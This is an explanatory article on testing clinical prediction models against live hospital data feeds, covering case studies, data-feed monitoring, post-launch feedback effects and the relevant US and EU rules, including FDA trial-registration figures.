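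*DEPLOYR* offers three possible causes. The patients or their care may have changed, some inputs in the warehouse may not have been available live, and the team may have matched some items incorrectly between the two databases. The team did not extract the live patients' data again from the warehouse, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. The patients did differ in age, as those with a magnesium test were on average 62 years old in the live trial and 53 in the stored data.

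The models were more accurate when more inputs were available, and the number available differed between stored and live data. The paper suggests giving no prediction for patients with fewer than a minimum number of inputs. That might raise the measured accuracy, but patients with many inputs may be easier to predict anyway, and the rule would leave new patients without a score.

The computing for the trial cost less than $300. Staff are the main expense, since a hospital needs engineers to connect the data, specialists in the record system and people to analyse the results.

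### Faults that accuracy does not reveal

The Stanford model that predicts genetic test results for blood cancers lost no measurable accuracy on live data, but some input distributions differed between the warehouse and the live system even though Kim and colleagues had carefully matched each input. During the study, the laboratory also expanded the genetic test to cover more genes, which could change how often the test finds a mutation and therefore the outcome the model predicts.

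Kim and colleagues conclude that the model was robust to these changes. That may be true, but its live AUROC was too uncertain to rule out a substantial loss of performance. Comparing the inputs revealed changes that could not be detected from the AUROC.

The UCLA model shows why the trial has to use the real update schedule. Its list of patients awaiting surgery refreshed every 15 minutes, but most of its clinical inputs refreshed only every six hours, because the software had to combine and check data from several tables. The system sent scores an average of 16.4 hours before the operation, so a six-hour delay would often do little harm. But in an emergency, if a patient's blood results worsened at 13:00 and surgery began at 15:00, the latest score could still reflect the morning's results.

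Wingert and colleagues also dropped the patient's location before surgery as an input because the record was unreliable. The system sometimes recorded the location as "perioperative" when the patient had come from a ward or intensive care. Such an input can be wrong even when no values are missing.

The UCLA trial was silent only for its first ten months. From March 2022, anaesthetists could see a list of patients with scores above 0.5. The published accuracy covers both periods.

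### What a silent trial cannot show

A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians will act on the model's output. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, distinguishes silent trials from interventional studies, which measure how the output changes decisions, further testing and patients' outcomes.

Results from two of the models above suggest how small that change can be. When the Stanford model and a doctor disagreed about a genetic test, Kim and colleagues showed the model's estimate to other blood specialists, who adjusted their own estimates in only 20% of cases and never enough to cross 50%. The model was about as accurate as the doctors on average, but it might not have changed any decisions.

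At UCLA, anaesthetists reported reviewing 260 cases and intervening in 35, for example by ordering more tests before surgery. Mortality did not change significantly. The survey had a response rate of 9.4%, and the list of scores was easy to ignore, so the result is better evidence about that way of presenting scores than about the model.

Once staff respond to a model's alerts, their actions change the data. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. If staff prevent 15 of these cases, the model's positive predictive value appears to fall from 30% to 15%, although its predictions are as good as before. Wingert and colleagues warn that recalibrating the model on such data could stop it flagging the patients whom the alerts had helped.

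The effect would be worse for the 12 laboratory models. If a doctor cancels a test because the model predicts a normal result, there is no result to check the prediction against. The remaining data would come mostly from the tests that are hardest to predict.

One solution is to withhold a small share of alerts at random and compare outcomes. This is ethical only if the hospital is unsure whether the alerts help. For models that show only scores above a threshold, *DEPLOYR* also suggests comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. At UCLA, a patient who scored 0.51 was put on the list and a patient who scored 0.49 was not, although two such patients are nearly alike. This comparison reveals little about patients with very high scores.

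### Monitoring the feed after launch

Accuracy is a slow alarm. A hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days must wait a month for each outcome, and then collect enough of them. It can check the feed itself within hours. The examples here are invented:

| What to measure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to arrival, for each source | X-ray reports take six hours instead of three | Fewer radiologists on duty |
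| Share of patients with each input, by hours since admission | Lactate results at hour six fall from 20% of patients to 5% | A new test code that the model's software does not recognise |
| Share of scheduled runs that finish | 20 of 24 hourly runs | A database outage |
| Distribution of each input and of the scores | Average glucose drops to an eighteenth of its usual value | A change of units |
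| Accuracy, calibration and number of alerts | Twice as many alerts as last month | Any of the above, or sicker patients |

If an update renames a drug, software that counts prescriptions under the old name will return zero for every patient, and the model will treat everyone as not taking the drug. A check for missing values will not catch this error because no value is blank. The hospital would notice only if it tracked how many patients have a count above zero.

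The hospital should count missed runs separately, because patients without a score do not appear in the accuracy figures. If the feed fails on the busiest nights, the model's measured accuracy might even improve. The hospital should therefore calculate accuracy over all patients who should have received a score, including those who did not.

Existing systems do some of this. *DEPLOYR* saves each score with its inputs, adds the outcome once it is known, and shows accuracy and the distribution of inputs on a dashboard. The UCLA system logs its runs and alerts staff when a data transfer or calculation fails.

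Some alarms will be harmless, because the share of patients with a lactate result also falls when doctors order fewer tests. Before launch, the hospital should decide who investigates alarms and who may switch the model off.

### What standards and laws require

None of the main standards and laws makes a test on the live feed a general condition for using a prediction model. These are the nearest provisions, as of early December 2026:

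| Standard or law | Status | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Voluntary tool for judging studies | Were the inputs available when the model is meant to run? |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Checklist for authors | Report how and when each input was measured |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Checklist for authors | Report how the system obtained its inputs in early clinical use |
| US device rules | In force | Guidance recommends prospective trials |
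| US health-IT certification | AI disclosure duty about to end | Disclose how the developer validated the tool |
| EU medical device law | In force | Support the device's claims with a clinical evaluation |
| EU AI Act | Duties for medical devices not yet in force | Test before sale, optionally in real-world conditions |

PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool, reports that it has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Answering "no" or "probably no" to an evaluation question signals a high risk of bias. According to another review, *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the tool also covers whether inputs are available when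 the model is meant to be used. The Illinois model should fail on this point because it needed discharge codes four hours after arrival.

However, reviewers can judge availability only if the study reports it. TRIPOD+AI tells authors to report when they measured each input, which is the event time. An author can follow that instruction without mentioning that the result arrived six hours later. The checklist also covers how users should handle unavailable inputs, which at least prompts authors to think about live use. Adding each input's availability time to the checklist would be a small change and would help reviewers considerably.

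DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which clinicians use a system's output to treat patients. Authors reporting these studies should describe how the system acquired its data and handled missing or poor-quality values. DECIDE-AI applies only to teams that run such a study, so it does not cover silent trials, which come one stage earlier.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, even for high-risk technologies. The agency can still ask for clinical data on a particular device.

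The FDA never reviews many of the models that run on hospital records. US law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Many hospitals used Epic's original sepsis model, which came as part of the company's record software and did not have FDA clearance.

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to disclose 31 facts about the tool, including how they validated it, how well it performs and how they will monitor it. Developers have not had to test on live data, but hospitals have been able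 to look up what kind of validation was done.

That duty is about to end. The original proposal, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, along with these AI "model cards". The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria but still eliminates the cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* lists the effective date as December 28, 2026, with some parts taking effect on January 1, 2027.

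ONC made the proposal partly because the cards had not demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A card that reports only a good AUROC on stored records is little help to a hospital worried about late data. But without the cards, a hospital that wants to know how a vendor tested its model will have to ask, and preferably put the answer in the contract.

EU medical device law requires manufacturers to back their claims with a clinical evaluation, but it does not require data from a hospital's live feed. Under the AI Act, developers must also test high-risk systems before sale against measures set in advance, though testing in real-world conditions is optional. High-risk systems include most AI devices that need outside certification.

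The AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem in its rules for systems already in use. Hospitals that control a system's input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028.

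### How many authorised devices have a registered trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered prospective trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They found trials for 34, or 2.5%.

| Field | Share with a registered trial | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller specialties combined | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
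| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anaesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |

Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices and pulls down the overall share that had a trial. Among the other 298 devices, 31 (10.4%) had one. Many radiology tools analyse a single scan that is complete when the software receives it, so late laboratory results and nursing entries hardly affect them. Imaging tools that also need earlier scans or the patient's record are more vulnerable to late or missing data.

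The count does not measure testing on live data. It may leave out trials that began after authorisation, because Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials through links on the FDA's summary pages. It also includes four trials they classed as retrospective, and even a prospective study can collect new patients' data and run the model only once the records are complete. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect result, and three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

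*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier review, found a similar pattern. Of the 691 devices it examined, all cleared up to 2023, only 305 had a report of how the maker collected the test data. For 252 of those (83%), the collection was purely retrospective.

Neither study can show how many models have been through a silent trial, because hospitals can run one as internal quality work without registering it or publishing the result. Both counts also exclude models that need no FDA authorisation.
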